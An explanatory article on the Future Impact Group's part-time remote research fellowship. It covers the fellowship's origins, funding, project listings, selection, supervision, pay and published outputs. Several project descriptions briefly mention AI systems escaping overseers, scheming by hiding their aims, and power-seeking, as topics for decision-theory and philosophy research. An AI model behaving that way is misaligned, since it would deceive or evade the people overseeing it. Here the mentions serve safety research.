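# The Future Impact Group fellowship: how its part-time remote research and mentorship model works

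## What the Future Impact Group is and how its fellowship came about

The Future Impact Group (FIG) runs a part-time, remote research fellowship. Its fellows study how governments should respond to artificial intelligence, how philosophy might help make AI safe, and whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. An established researcher, whom FIG calls the project lead, proposes a project. FIG advertises it and helps the lead choose fellows from the applicants, and the lead and fellows then work together online for about twelve weeks. The work takes roughly a day a week, so fellows can keep a job or continue a degree. They usually produce a piece of writing such as a blog post, policy memo or literature review, and occasionally an academic paper.

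FIG brings in applicants and organises support that a busy lead probably would not, though a researcher could recruit an assistant without it. Future Impact Group's *Our Fellowship*, a description from early 2025, lists shared working sessions, help when a project runs into trouble, career guidance and guest speakers. It also calls the fellows "research associates", FIG's other name for the same role.

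In their 2025 statement *Our Vision for FIG*, Mehta and Dawes, who then ran FIG, argue that such a programme is needed because most openings for people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems are full-time, in person and in "just a handful of cities". Newcomers also struggle to decide which problem to take up. A civil servant in Canberra, for example, would have to resign and move before finding out whether AI policy research suited them. FIG wants to reach people in that position, whom Dawes describes as early- to mid-career and either speeding up a research career or switching into one.

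This is a belief about the job market, and Mehta and Dawes offer no figures for it. The model also assumes, though they don't say so, that a few hours of a newcomer's work each week is worth the time a senior researcher spends on supervision. Many well-known researchers have offered projects, which suggests they think it is at least worth trying.

### From Oxford research groups to a remote fellowship

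FIG began in 2023 as the Oxford Future Impact Group. According to *Suryansh Mehta*, a profile in The Org's online staff directory, it started that August with five academic research groups under the Oxford name. The profile is weak evidence for the month, but Mehta also gives 2023 as the year.

The first audience was narrower than today's. Oxford Future Impact Group talked about giving "top students" the skills to work on pressing problems. Postgraduate, postdoctoral and professional researchers led the groups, and students and early-career professionals joined to gain research experience. The organisers particularly wanted postgraduates to apply, but undergraduates with relevant skills could too.

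Much of the present fellowship already existed in those groups. In the Oxford Effective International Development Group, which worked on global health and poverty, Oxford Future Impact Group put members into teams of two to five that met weekly. It gave each team a short project to finish within a term and asked members for a few hours a week alongside their studies. The three project leads were Bruce Tsai, a doctor who had researched global health at the think tank Rethink Priorities; Julian Jamison, an economics professor at Exeter; and Jessica Rapson, a statistician who had spent three years working for the Canadian government. Their projects included monitoring antimicrobial resistance, analysing wellbeing surveys and simulating the effects of a universal basic income. The organisers expected most members, particularly those with relevant expertise, to take on a small project of their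 own rather than work as a research assistant.

Two of the other groups look like direct forerunners of FIG's current work. In the Oxford Group on AI Policy, Oxford Future Impact Group had people work on questions such as how advanced AI would affect economic growth and which standards or regulations might reduce its harms. It described Oxford Philosophy for Safe AI as a team that used philosophical tools to reduce "society-scale risks from AI". Mehta organised all three groups and gave the same two reasons when recruiting for them: more people would work on questions the organisers cared about, and members would learn whether such a career suited them.

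Between then and early 2025, FIG replaced the Oxford term with a twelve-week round and moved its work online, though it still held an in-person Research Residency in spring 2024, where Mehta was among those who presented research. FIG also dropped global health. Mehta and Dawes describe the early range as running "from digital minds to global health" ("digital minds" is another name for AI systems that might be sentient), and say that they now concentrate on two areas that could have an outsized effect on the long-term future. They do not explain how they weighed these against the areas they gave up. Mehta had already moved from research on cost-effective global health programmes to AI safety at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

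The two areas in that statement were AI policy and philosophy for safe AI, with AI sentience as a branch of the second. By the autumn, AI sentience had become a third area, according to *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*, a notice for the round that closed to applicants on 19 October 2025. The change was mostly in labelling, because six researchers had already offered projects on sentience in the Spring 2025 round. Four of them were from one Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute.

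### The three research areas

AI policy projects look for ways governments could deal with AI, and they draw on economics and law as much as on computer science. Future Impact Group advertised fifteen of them for its Spring 2025 round. In one, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI wanted a fellow to find out whether companies release AI models later in Britain and the EU than in the United States, and if so why. In another, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, noted that national accounts measure consumption and investment only from a human point of view, and wanted a fellow to help build indicators of the growing share of economic activity that serves AI itself.

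FIG uses the name "philosophy for safe AI" for work that applies academic philosophy to the design of AI systems. Much of it uses decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. For instance, Elliott Thornley of the Global Priorities Institute offered to supervise work on whether training AI agents to be impatient would help to keep them under control. The rough idea is that an agent that gives little weight to the distant future has less to gain from a slow plan to escape its overseers. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation was working on the difference between a threat and an offer, which has no satisfactory formal theory, and needed someone to test a draft theory in experiments with AI agents.

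Despite its name, the area also includes a fair amount of technical work that doesn't call for a philosopher. Under the same heading, Future Impact Group advertised machine-learning research at the Center for AI Safety and a project at METR, which tests what AI models can do, on measuring how well AI systems carry out AI research.

AI sentience projects are about whether artificial agents can have experiences that feel good or bad to them, and what people should do if they can, or if nobody can tell. Some of the work is conceptual and some is closer to measurement. Derek Shiller and colleagues at Rethink Priorities were building a model to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious, partly by comparing capacities such as attention and learning across machines, humans and animals. Patrick Butlin wanted fellows to devise cheap experiments to test whether existing language models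 have stable preferences. Lucius Caviola used online surveys to study what people think about AI sentience and rights. None of the three projects assumes that any AI system is sentient.

### Who runs it and who pays

Mehta set FIG up in 2023 and held the title of co-founder and president in 2025. Mehta has Oxford degrees in philosophy, politics and economics and then in economics, and has also worked on a textbook on AI risk with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Luke Dawes, the managing director, describes helping to found FIG as well. Dawes had been an Australian diplomat in Tehran and later taught AI governance to officials for the course provider BlueDot Impact.

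Mehta has also worked for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and makes grants, many of them concerned with AI. In the Spring 2025 round, Mehta was listed among FIG's project leads as Longview's content director, looking for fellows to write confidential memos for Longview's donors. By August 2026 Mehta was chief of staff of Longview's AI grantmaking programme, according to Longview's staff profile, *Suryansh Mehta*. The profile lists co-founding FIG as prior work, which suggests that Mehta no longer runs FIG, but it gives no date for a handover.

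The fellowship's largest known funding is a $219,133 grant recommended in December 2024 by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Open Philanthropy directs much of its money, gives the purpose as a "research mentorship program for topics in AI safety, AI policy, and other areas". It files the grant under capacity building for global catastrophic risks, which roughly means increasing the number of people able to work on very large dangers. Good Ventures does not state how many months or rounds the grant was meant to cover, so the cost per fellow can't be calculated from it. Mehta and Dawes do not name any funders in their statement.

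Some of the organisations that host projects also pay fellows. In Spring 2025, Google DeepMind was to pay the fellows who wrote policy memos for it, and Longview offered an hourly rate for its donor memos. Most of the AI policy projects in that round were advertised without any mention of pay.

### The additions of 2026

Early in 2026, FIG ran a round centred on one researcher, Yoshua Bengio. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, a notice on an opportunities board for the effective altruism movement, advertised places on three policy projects with Bengio and senior Mila staff, with applications due by 13 February 2026. The projects covered insurance and legal liability for AI, the danger that AI concentrates power in a few hands, and military AI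 and its safety risks.

The Bengio round had the usual length and part-time, remote format, but FIG and its partner had settled more in advance. In an ordinary round, many leads bring unrelated projects, and a fellow may or may not end up as an author. In Spring 2025, for example, Thornley wanted a blog post first and perhaps a joint paper later, while Butlin offered the possibility of a co-authored paper for exceptional work. The Bengio round promised from the outset academic-style reports with Bengio as a co-author. It was also open to people from insurance, economics or defence policy without a strong background in AI. The board states that an AI wrote the text of its notice and asks readers to report inconsistencies, so an applicant would have wanted to see FIG's own terms before relying on the promise of authorship. People whose skills did not fit the three projects could register their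 interest in later rounds.

The other addition is also called a fellowship, but it is a different kind of thing. In the summer of 2026 Longview invited applications for work on digital minds, and the call included a set of Digital Minds Career Development Fellowships. Applications were first due on 10 July, but zdgroff (2026), in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, announced on Longview's behalf that the deadline had moved to 24 July. The call has since closed.

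An ordinary FIG fellow joins somebody else's project for twelve weeks and fits it around other commitments. Under Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026), a career development fellow instead proposes their own plan, lasting from a few months to a year, and receives a stipend towards living costs. The stipend depends on the length of the fellowship, the local cost of living and the person's experience. The plan might be a degree, an unpaid internship, independent study or time between two jobs. The award does not include a project lead, and Longview expected that successful applicants would typically be degree students or people who already had a mentor. It gave priority to those who could not easily do the work without its money.

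Longview Philanthropy hoped its scheme would attract, among others, people who were finishing a programme such as FIG or MATS, a full-time AI safety research programme, and wanted to keep working with the same mentor. Twelve part-time weeks is a short time to research a question as unsettled as machine consciousness, and a stipend would let a promising fellow continue without another job. Longview wanted to support this because it regards the small number of people working on digital minds as the main obstacle to progress in the field.

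Longview issued the call and provided the funding for the new scheme. FIG's role was to arrange networking for applicants and fellows and to help Longview review the applications. The applicants could well include FIG's own former fellows, and FIG's co-founder held a senior post at Longview. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, and FIG presumably knows some of the candidates' work better than anyone else does. Still, Longview's published criteria contain no rule for how a reviewer from FIG should treat an application from a FIG fellow.

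## How projects are listed and fellows are chosen

Each round starts with project leads writing short descriptions of the work, the background a fellow should have and what the fellow should produce. FIG publishes the descriptions, and candidates apply to the particular projects that suit them. FIG and the lead then interview shortlisted candidates, and offers follow.

In Spring 2025 this produced 31 listings, 15 on AI policy and 16 on philosophy for safe AI and AI sentience. Leads filled in the template with very different levels of detail. Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum, which works on international AI agreements, even asked for someone who could use a citation manager. Andreas Mogensen of the Global Priorities Institute sketched some lines of research on the moral standing of AI systems and invited academics and PhD students to get in touch, but didn't specify an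 output or a deadline.

### The calendar

Future Impact Group (FIG) opened applications for that round on 13 February 2025 and closed them at the end of Saturday 8 March, though applicants could ask for an extension. It held interviews in late March, then made decisions and started the fellowship in April, so successful candidates had a few weeks at most to rearrange a job or a degree. FIG had not fixed the exact start date when it advertised the round. Between the offer and the start, new fellows joined FIG's online communications platform and met their team.

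FIG also called the applications "rolling" and encouraged people to apply early. In a rolling process, organisers usually assess applications as they arrive and can fill the best places before the deadline. But FIG scheduled its interviews for after the deadline, so it's hard to tell how much applying early helped.

The project leads' timetables did not always match FIG's. Rob Trager and Nick Caputo of the Oxford Martin School wanted help organising meetings on the governance of open-source AI, and expected the work to begin at the end of February, before applications had closed. The first sections of another of Trager's projects, a research agenda for managing AI risk, were due to go out for comment by March, with publication in April, just as new fellows would be arriving. Trager may have hoped to take somebody on early, but it seems at least as likely that busy researchers wrote the listings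 around their own deadlines and nobody checked them against FIG's timetable.

FIG's notices for other rounds give only a closing date. The autumn 2024 round had a deadline of 28 September, the Winter 2025 round closed in October 2025, and the Bengio round closed in February 2026. Going by these dates, anyone who missed a deadline had to wait between four and seven months for the next one. The Bengio round was a poor substitute for an ordinary round because it had only three projects.

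People who find nothing suitable can submit an expression of interest in future rounds. FIG does not explain what it does with these, such as whether it contacts people when a matching project opens. Submitting one is probably still worthwhile. In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a directory for people outside the usual hiring routes, Larkin (2026) calls filling in such forms the most valuable thing to do when no programme is open.

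Candidates with their own research question could also apply by proposing a project. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, and Brad Saad of the Global Priorities Institute both invited proposals on the moral status of AI.

### What FIG counts as a project

The word "project" covers several quite different arrangements, and the differences affect what a candidate is really applying for.

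Some AI companies have published safety frameworks in which they promise to take particular precautions if a model turns out to be dangerous in particular ways. Siddiqui and Duan wanted to know whether countries could make similar promises to one another. Fellows would assess whether such commitments can work internationally, set out how to design them, and draft examples for specific dangers, such as openly available AI that helps rogue groups build weapons of mass destruction. Siddiqui and Duan wanted an exploratory blog post within a month and a full paper by the end of the twelve weeks.

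Elliott Thornley's listing, one of sixteen that Future Impact Group published in philosophy and sentience, offered seven possible topics, from which the fellow would choose one to write up. All seven were in what Thornley calls constructive decision theory, the use of decision theory to design artificial agents. One topic was how to detect scheming, where an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Another was whether developers should aim for an AI that accepts correction (corrigibility) or one that fully shares human goals. Dung's listing offered ten topics, ranging from evidence of power-seeking in AI systems to how to measure an AI system's wellbeing.

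Markus Anderljung went further. Besides the study of delayed model releases, Anderljung offered to supervise a fellow who would shape a piece of AI governance research from start to finish. Anderljung supplied a list of ideas and asked applicants to describe, in as much detail as possible, what they would produce and how. That makes the application close to a research proposal, which is a lot to ask of someone new to the field, but it gives the lead much better evidence than a CV would.

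The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, offered a place in a research programme that was already running. According to its listing, the place "isn't for a specific project". The fellow would join one of the centre's research leads on whatever technical work was under way. This might suit an experienced machine-learning researcher, but they could not judge beforehand whether the topic would interest them.

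Unlike the other listings, METR's was in effect a job advertisement. It described a real research need but stated that METR was "primarily excited to offer full-time roles". Some readers may have been glad to see it, but it offered little to anyone with only a day a week to spare.

Other leads wanted help with a larger piece of work or a steady supply of writing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was preparing a playbook for how the US executive branch should respond to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). A fellow would take on one part of it, such as how the government might use its contracts to steer AI companies. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wanted policy memos of two to four pages on request, usually within a week. Krier's fellows would practice writing quickly for a demanding reader rather than spend twelve weeks on a question of their own.

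### Who can apply

FIG sets few general requirements. Its autumn 2024 call welcomed everyone from students to mid-career professionals and urged people to apply even if they were unsure they were a good fit. In Spring 2025 it said the leads were looking for postgraduates in several fields, people with machine learning experience, specialists in decision and game theory, and "well-read generalists" who had already produced good writing. Individual leads set the requirements that count, and these vary widely.

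A project on metascience, the study of how research makes progress, was among the most open to applicants. It had "no hard requirements", though research or writing experience would help. The lead, whom FIG names only as Mauricio B, wanted a team to work out what governments and private funders could learn from metascience about paying for AI safety research, such as whether it is better to give ordinary grants or to promise in advance to buy a technology once somebody has developed it.

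The Center for AI Safety wanted someone who had taken several deep learning courses and co-authored a conference paper, ideally at a top conference. METR's ideal candidate was more experienced still, and unlikely to need a fellowship to get into the field. That person had published several first-author papers at leading machine-learning conferences, worked on the teams that train the largest models, or spent years solving hard engineering or research problems at a company that trains them.

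Most leads fell between these. Siddiqui and Duan would take advanced undergraduates, and Lewis Hammond preferred postgraduates but was open to talented students near the end of a first degree. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies what "values" means in discussions of aligning AI with human values, wanted a philosopher with a postgraduate degree. Lifland considered significant experience in the US executive branch ideal, but told people to lean towards applying if in doubt.

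Some requirements covered expertise the project lead lacked. Hammond wanted to draw lessons for governing AI agents from the rules on algorithmic trading, where programs already trade with one another at high speed. Hammond admitted to not being an expert in finance, law or economics, so a fellow needed a background in at least one of them. Other requirements were practical. Krier's fellows needed the right to work where they lived and had to be able to answer urgent requests during British business hours, which can be awkward for someone in Sydney even though the programme is remote.

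Chi Nguyen, an independent researcher, planned to work with two colleagues to collect criticisms of philosophical arguments, most of them flawed on purpose, and use them to train an AI system to tell good reasoning from bad. The arguments would come mainly from decision theory, especially Newcomb-like problems, in which someone has predicted your choice and acted on the prediction before you choose. Candidates could qualify with either programming experience with language models or a background in philosophy. Philosophers who knew little about Newcomb-like problems could still apply if they were willing to do 15 hours of reading first.

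Nguyen also wanted those candidates to have a good record in some other technical part of philosophy, such as infinite ethics, which deals with comparing outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value. Proof of ability in philosophy could be published papers, coursework or even excellent comments on an online forum.

In fourteen of the round's 31 listings, leads asked for somebody who could work independently or with little supervision. This is understandable, since leads are giving up spare hours, but it fits poorly with the idea of a programme for people who are finding out whether research suits them. Beginners who need close guidance may find fewer projects open to them than FIG's general invitation suggests.

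### Choosing by project

The main argument for this system is that it matches fellows to the needs of each project. Someone who knows securities law but has never trained a neural network might rank low in a general pool of AI safety applicants, yet be exactly the person Hammond needed. Leads also have a reason to make time for fellows they helped choose, and candidates can read a listing and rule themselves out before anyone spends time on an interview.

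The drawback is that a strong generalist may be left without a place. Suppose a candidate comes second for three projects. Each lead has chosen sensibly, but the candidate gets nothing, while someone weaker gets into a project with few applicants. A central organiser could notice this and suggest a different lead. FIG could do this because it takes part in the interviews, but it hasn't said whether it does. Nor has it said who decides if FIG and a lead disagree, or whether all leads score candidates in the same way. The question of who decides was even odder for the Longview memos, because the lead was Mehta, FIG's co-founder.

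SPAR, another part-time remote programme that matches people with AI safety mentors, offers some evidence on how much the choice of project matters. It judges each project application separately. In its Fall 2025 round, SPAR accepted 13% of applicants to one or two projects, 20% of those who chose three to five, and 33% of those who chose six to ten.

SPAR's figures are close to what would be expected if each application were a separate draw with the same odds. Someone with a 13% chance from two applications would then have about a 34% chance from six. If mentors all agreed about who was good, extra applications would help little. Keener or better-prepared people probably send more applications, which would explain part of the rise, so mentors' choices may not be independent. Still, the figures suggest that a rejection from one project is weak evidence about a person's chances at another.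 FIG invited people to apply to its "confirmed projects" without saying how many they could choose, and applicants would do well to try several.

Matching by project also creates more steps where something can go wrong. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes being rejected by every SPAR project. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag then wrote to ask about the result and were surprised by it. They had apparently misunderstood how the selection worked. yeedrag got a place after talking to Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR. An applicant whose mentors had not written would have believed the rejection. This is one applicant's account of a different programme, and FIG's part in the interviews may make this kind of misunderstanding less likely.

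FIG does not appear to publish application numbers, acceptance numbers or acceptance rates for any round. The nearest figures come from similar programmes. yeedrag puts the rate for that SPAR cohort at around 18%, with large differences between projects. Larkin cites a May 2026 guide in which part-time remote programmes accept close to 20% of applicants and selective full-time ones accept 3–10%. One in five is therefore a reasonable but rough first guess for FIG. A project with Yoshua Bengio presumably attracted more applicants than one that required knowledge of price indices.

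FIG also doesn't seem to have published any check on whether its interviews identify the people who go on to do good research. A student group at Yale tried a similar check for its own fellowship, a discussion-based introduction to effective altruism. Interviewers had scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the organisers had admitted roughly the top fifteen each time. They later ranked the fellows in each intake by how involved they had become, with the group's president at the top and people who had dropped out for good at the bottom. They compared this ranking with the one from the interviews for four intakes in 2019 and 2020.

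On the measure they used, 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The results were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, so the scores were almost useless for predicting who would stay involved. The organisers planned to accept everyone above a basic standard in their next intake, as far as they had room.

Critics pointed out that the organisers could only follow the people they had admitted, a problem called range restriction. Height has little to do with pay among professional basketball players because they are all already tall, but teams should still choose tall players. The organisers replied that in both spring intakes they had interviewed just 22 people and accepted most of them, and that the scores did no better there. That is a fair reply, but the groups were tiny, with at most 17 people in each ranking. For autumn 2019 the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.37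 to 0.69, so the scores could have been quite useful that term without the organisers being able to detect it.

All of this applies only loosely to FIG. The Yale group measured enthusiasm for a student society, while a FIG lead wants to know whether someone can run a survey or write a clear memo. A candidate's past work is decent evidence of that. But FIG's interviewers probably can't reliably separate closely matched candidates either, which matters when a lead has only one or two places to give. FIG could run a better test than Yale's, because its leads see the finished research and could compare it with their interview notes. It would also need to find out what happened to the people it turned down.

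## What happens during the twelve weeks

Future Impact Group (FIG) has raised the number of hours it asks of fellows. It advertised 5–10 hours a week for the autumn 2024 and spring 2025 rounds, or 60–120 hours over the twelve weeks. *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship* lists 8 or more hours a week, a minimum of 96 in total, and *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio* lists about 10 or more, a minimum of roughly 120. Both notices are AI-written, but if their figures are right, the old maximum became the minimum in under two years. FIG hasn't explained the change. The Bengio round may have been a special case because it promised a co-authored report, but it's also plausible that fellows working five hours a week weren't getting enough done.

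A full-time researcher would work 60 hours in a week and a half and 120 in three weeks. Some leads wanted more than 120 hours. The Center for AI Safety asked for at least 15 hours a week, or 180 over the round. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, also wanted someone to write articles of 1,000 to 2,000 words, one a month or ideally one a fortnight, and expected each to take 20 hours or more. At 20 hours each, that is roughly 5 to 10 hours a week, which fits FIG's range as long as no article overruns.

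Other leads expected the work to take longer than the twelve weeks. Eli Lifland hoped to publish the full playbook for the US executive branch in three to six months, though a fellow's part might finish sooner. Chi Nguyen didn't know how long the collection of flawed philosophical arguments would take, but a similar dataset had taken several months. Patrick Butlin might invite a fellow whose project went well to continue in the second half of 2025.

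These figures are what FIG and the leads asked for. FIG does not appear to have published how many hours fellows actually work or how many drop out.

### Supervision

FIG lets leads decide how to supervise, and their plans vary widely. Markus Anderljung was among the most hands-off in Spring 2025. According to Future Impact Group, a fellow doing independent research on AI governance would mostly get asynchronous comments from him about once a fortnight. The two could meet if the fellow needed general direction, background or an introduction.

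That means a fellow gets about six sets of comments during the fellowship, with 10 to 20 hours of work between one set and the next. A fellow who misunderstood the question at the start could lose a sixth of the project before Anderljung noticed. But someone who already knows how to run a project may prefer this to a weekly call, and Anderljung did ask for people with the drive to lead their own research.

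Brad Saad tentatively planned a weekly meeting where everyone in the group would report progress and give feedback. They would find mistakes sooner, and Saad could help several people in the same hour. But the fellows' projects might have little in common. One fellow could be summarising what the academic literature implies about the moral status of AI, while another built a website where visitors enter their own estimates of a risk and see the combined result. Saad would probably have to supply most of the expert criticism, while the other fellows helped spot unclear writing and keep people to their deadlines.

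Leonard Dung's timetable was the most detailed of the three that Future Impact Group published with the Spring 2025 philosophy projects. In the first month, fellows would read for an overview of the literature and a first idea of which considerations matter most. In the second, they would study the topic in more depth and outline a paper, which they would begin writing in the third. Dung expected to work closely with them throughout. Afterwards, they could continue the paper alone or with Dung.

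At FIG's stated hours, a fellow has 20 to 40 hours for reading in the first month. That is enough to get started on a topic such as computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is sufficient for having a mind, but not to master it. Dung's plan seems realistic because it doesn't include a finished paper by week twelve. Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan wanted a full paper by then, but allowed for review and publication to continue afterward.

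Butlin's project on agency and moral status had a more modest target, a summary of 8 to 15 pages. Butlin expected the philosophical literature to contain too many relevant ideas for one project, so fellows would have to choose which to pursue. One of Lewis Hammond's projects, on which cooperative skills in AI systems are hard to misuse, required turning confusing concepts into formal definitions. Hammond warned that people without a taste for this would find it "slow and unenjoyable".

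One fellow has described joining a team that worked with Jeff Sebo of New York University. The team included several FIG fellows and collaborators at the university's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, and it had three connected projects on digital minds. The first would adapt principles from research on humans and animals into a research ethics framework for AI systems that might be sentient. The second was about how to tell where one digital mind ends and another begins, for example when several are connected. The third was about whether an AI system could have a body in some meaningful sense without being biological.

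This fellow, who had already published a peer-reviewed article on artificial sentience, worked mainly on the ethics framework and gave feedback on the other two projects. The aim was a public report that researchers, policymakers and institutions could use before anyone is confident about whether digital minds have experiences. The account was written at the start of the work and describes the plan, so it isn't evidence of how good the supervision was. It does show that each fellow had more colleagues thinking about closely related problems than in the arrangement Anderljung offered.

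### What FIG itself supplies

FIG itself mostly provides the structure around the projects. In early 2025, it listed co-working sessions, help with problems, career guidance, guest speakers, research sprints, networking, and opening and closing events. In an online co-working session, people typically join a call and each do their own work alongside the others. A research sprint is usually a short period of concentrated work towards a particular result. FIG doesn't explain how it runs either of these, or how often.

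The help with problems could be the most valuable item on the list. A fellow whose lead has stopped answering emails is in an awkward position, because the lead is senior, busy and possibly a future referee. FIG can chase the lead so that the fellow doesn't have to complain. The events are harder to judge because they could reduce the time for research. A fellow with five hours a week who spent one of them in a team meeting and another listening to a speaker would lose two-fifths of their research time, and FIG doesn't say whether such events count towards the weekly hours. Co-working sessions wouldn't take time from research, since the fellow would be doing the work anyway.

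The early Oxford groups offered some of this in person. Oxford Global Priorities Research, which studied questions such as whose welfare matters morally, also asked for 5–10 hours a week and held its weekly team meetings over meals. The spring 2024 Research Residency was in person too, and Elliott Thornley, who later offered the decision theory projects, watched at least one of the presentations. FIG has said little else about the residency. It has not said how long the residency lasted or whether it paid for travel, and it did not list a residency among the fellowship's features in early 2025.

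The plan for the Bengio round included structured supervision, research sprints and joint sessions run with Mila, so it sounds more closely managed than an ordinary round.

### Pay

Fellows are probably unpaid unless the organisation hosting the project decides to pay them. FIG doesn't say this outright, but its Spring 2025 listings strongly suggest it. Two of the 31 definitely offered pay. Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind wrote that a project on how AI affects workers "may be funded", and METR mentioned salaries only for its full-time jobs. The other 27 did not mention paying the fellow. Séb Krier, by contrast, explicitly said that the DeepMind policy memos were paid work and that their writers would still get the usual benefits of the fellowship.

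For the memos to Longview's donors, Mehta offered £30 to £50 an hour and promised payment for all time worked. Somebody who worked 5–10 hours a week for all twelve weeks would earn between £1,800 and £6,000, but this income wasn't guaranteed because Longview would pay for projects as they came up. Fellows on unpaid projects contribute time worth roughly the same amount, if an hour of their work is worth about as much as a Longview writer's.

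The listing did not give DeepMind's rate, and the workload was heavy. Krier expected about two memos a week from people working 5–10 hours, or 2.5 to 5 hours per memo. In that time, a fellow would have to understand the question, read the existing research and write two to four pages that needed hardly any editing. Suggested topics included the rules on buying AI in a particular country and a comparison of AI companies' safety policies. Hendrycks allowed at least 20 hours for pieces of perhaps similar length.

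The comparison is a little unfair, since Hendrycks wanted polished articles for the public and Krier wanted answers to specific questions. Still, 2.5 hours is very little time to write about an unfamiliar subject. Either Krier expected people to know a good deal already, or some weeks would run well past ten hours. Applicants therefore had good reason to ask whether DeepMind paid by the hour or by the memo.

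In the program's Oxford days, Oxford Global Priorities Research had limited funding for applicants who could not otherwise have joined. FIG did not repeat this offer in its Spring 2025 listings. Project leads could also find outside funding. In January 2024, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the effective altruism community, made a grant of about $4,700 for Jessica Rapson to spend six weeks as a lead researcher on FIG's global development projects, according to Longterm Wiki's *6-week stipend to support role as a lead researcher*. Because she was leading projects, the grant isn't evidence that ordinary fellows received stipends.

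### What fellows have produced

By autumn 2024, FIG was telling applicants that earlier participants had written blog posts for think tanks and co-authored papers "under consideration at NeurIPS and ICML", two of the leading machine-learning conferences. "Under consideration" means only that the papers had been submitted, and the conferences reject most submissions. Other participants, it said, had written confidential memos to support meetings with American, European and Chinese companies that rent out computing power. FIG gave no titles or numbers, and outsiders cannot check the memos.

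Some of the fellows' work is private, so a list of publications will not include everything they do. Longview's memos were confidential, although fellows could list the work on a CV and ask for a reference. Nguyen warned that the team might publish only part of its results, because training AI to reason better about philosophy could make it more capable in general, and because a test becomes less useful once its questions are public.

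Some projects were meant to produce public work, so their results can be checked. The clearest success is *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what happens when some people have much better AI agents than others. Hammond and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind advertised the project in Spring 2025 and described it as still rather under-specified. They wrote the paper with Matthew Sharp and Omer Bilgin, and it states that FIG and the Cooperative AI Foundation supported the work. The paper doesn't call Sharp or Bilgin a fellow, but they probably were.

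Hammond and Gabriel had worried about a world in which stronger agents exploit weaker ones and "might makes right". The finished paper is more balanced. Sharp and colleagues consider whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. Quality and quantity can partly make up for each other. Several limited agents may beat one advanced agent, especially if they differ in their tools or instructions, but each extra copy of the same agent adds less.

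Sharp and colleagues argue that this differs from older gaps in access to technology because an agent acts for its user. Someone with a hundred agents is more like an employer with a hundred staff than a person with a better computer, and the agents of rich and poor may end up bargaining directly with each other. But cheap agents could also help people who can't afford a lawyer or who struggle to claim benefits they are owed. Most of the evidence comes from other people's studies, and much of the argument is about technology that is only starting to spread. The paper proposes measurements, such as the performance gap between free and premium agents, and leaves what a fair distribution would be for later work.

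They first released the paper in October 2025, about six months after the round began, and were still revising it in August 2026. That is quick for research of this kind, but well beyond twelve weeks. It is unclear whether FIG's support included money or only recruitment and the usual help during the round.

Siddiqui and Duan's project on commitments between countries is harder to match to a published paper. The paper may exist under a different title, or the team may have written only a blog post. They may also never have found a suitable fellow, since a listing doesn't prove that anyone filled the place.

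The Digital Consciousness Model, for which Derek Shiller had sought a fellow, is a harder case because the research was published and attracted attention, but without mentioning FIG. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the evidence should change someone's mind about whether a system is conscious. The model covers thirteen "stances", some of them scientific theories of consciousness and others looser views, such as the idea that anything resembling a person in conversation is probably conscious. For each stance, it specifies which of twenty general features matter and how much. It uses 206 more specific indicators, mostly rated by experts, to assess whether a system has those features. It then averages the results, giving more weight to the stances that a separate group of thirteen experts found plausible.

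The main output is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the system is conscious than if it isn't. A ratio above 1 favours consciousness and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Shiller and colleagues got about 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens, 0.43 for the language models of 2024 and 0.05 for ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. On these figures, someone who initially gave a 2024 model a 50% chance of being conscious should lower that to roughly 30%.

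The numbers are based on surveys of very few experts. Sixteen filled in surveys about language models, ten of them only in part, while one did so for humans and one for ELIZA. Shiller and colleagues tell readers to rely on the comparisons between systems rather than on the probabilities. Even so, *The Economist* used the model with newer data for an article in August 2026.

We can't tell from the paper whether a FIG fellow made any difference to the model. The model compares different kinds of mind, which is the work Shiller wanted help with, so a fellow could well have contributed. But Rethink Priorities was already building the model when it advertised for help, and Shiller and colleagues thank several individuals and two audiences in their acknowledgements without mentioning FIG.

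### What became of former fellows

In its autumn 2024 call, FIG also reported that alumni had received offers from organisations including OpenAI, GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) and the British government's AI policy team. It added that past participants credited the fellowship with research experience, a clearer idea of how to use their careers and lasting professional contacts. These are good signs, though FIG should have some to report after a year of running projects.

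The job offers don't show how much the fellowship helped. FIG didn't say how many people had taken part by then, so the alumni with offers from these three impressive employers could be a large share of the total or a tiny one. It also didn't say whether the jobs were permanent or how soon after the fellowship the offers came. The larger problem is that FIG and its leads choose people who already look promising. A fellow with a good postgraduate degree and some published writing might have had the same offer without FIG, and might even have had it sooner by spending those 60 to 120 hours on job applications or an independent paper.

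Testimonials have the same weakness. People can usually tell whether they enjoyed a project and learned something from it, but they can't observe what they would have done without it. Testimonials are also less likely to come from people who had a bad time.

A job offer from a fellow's host organisation would be more persuasive, because the employer would have seen three months of the fellow's work and might never have met them without FIG. This could have happened at GovAI, whose researchers had led FIG projects. In the listing for the Longview memos, Mehta mentioned possible full-time roles for people who fitted in well. FIG has not said whether any alumni were hired this way.

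## How FIG compares with MATS and other programmes

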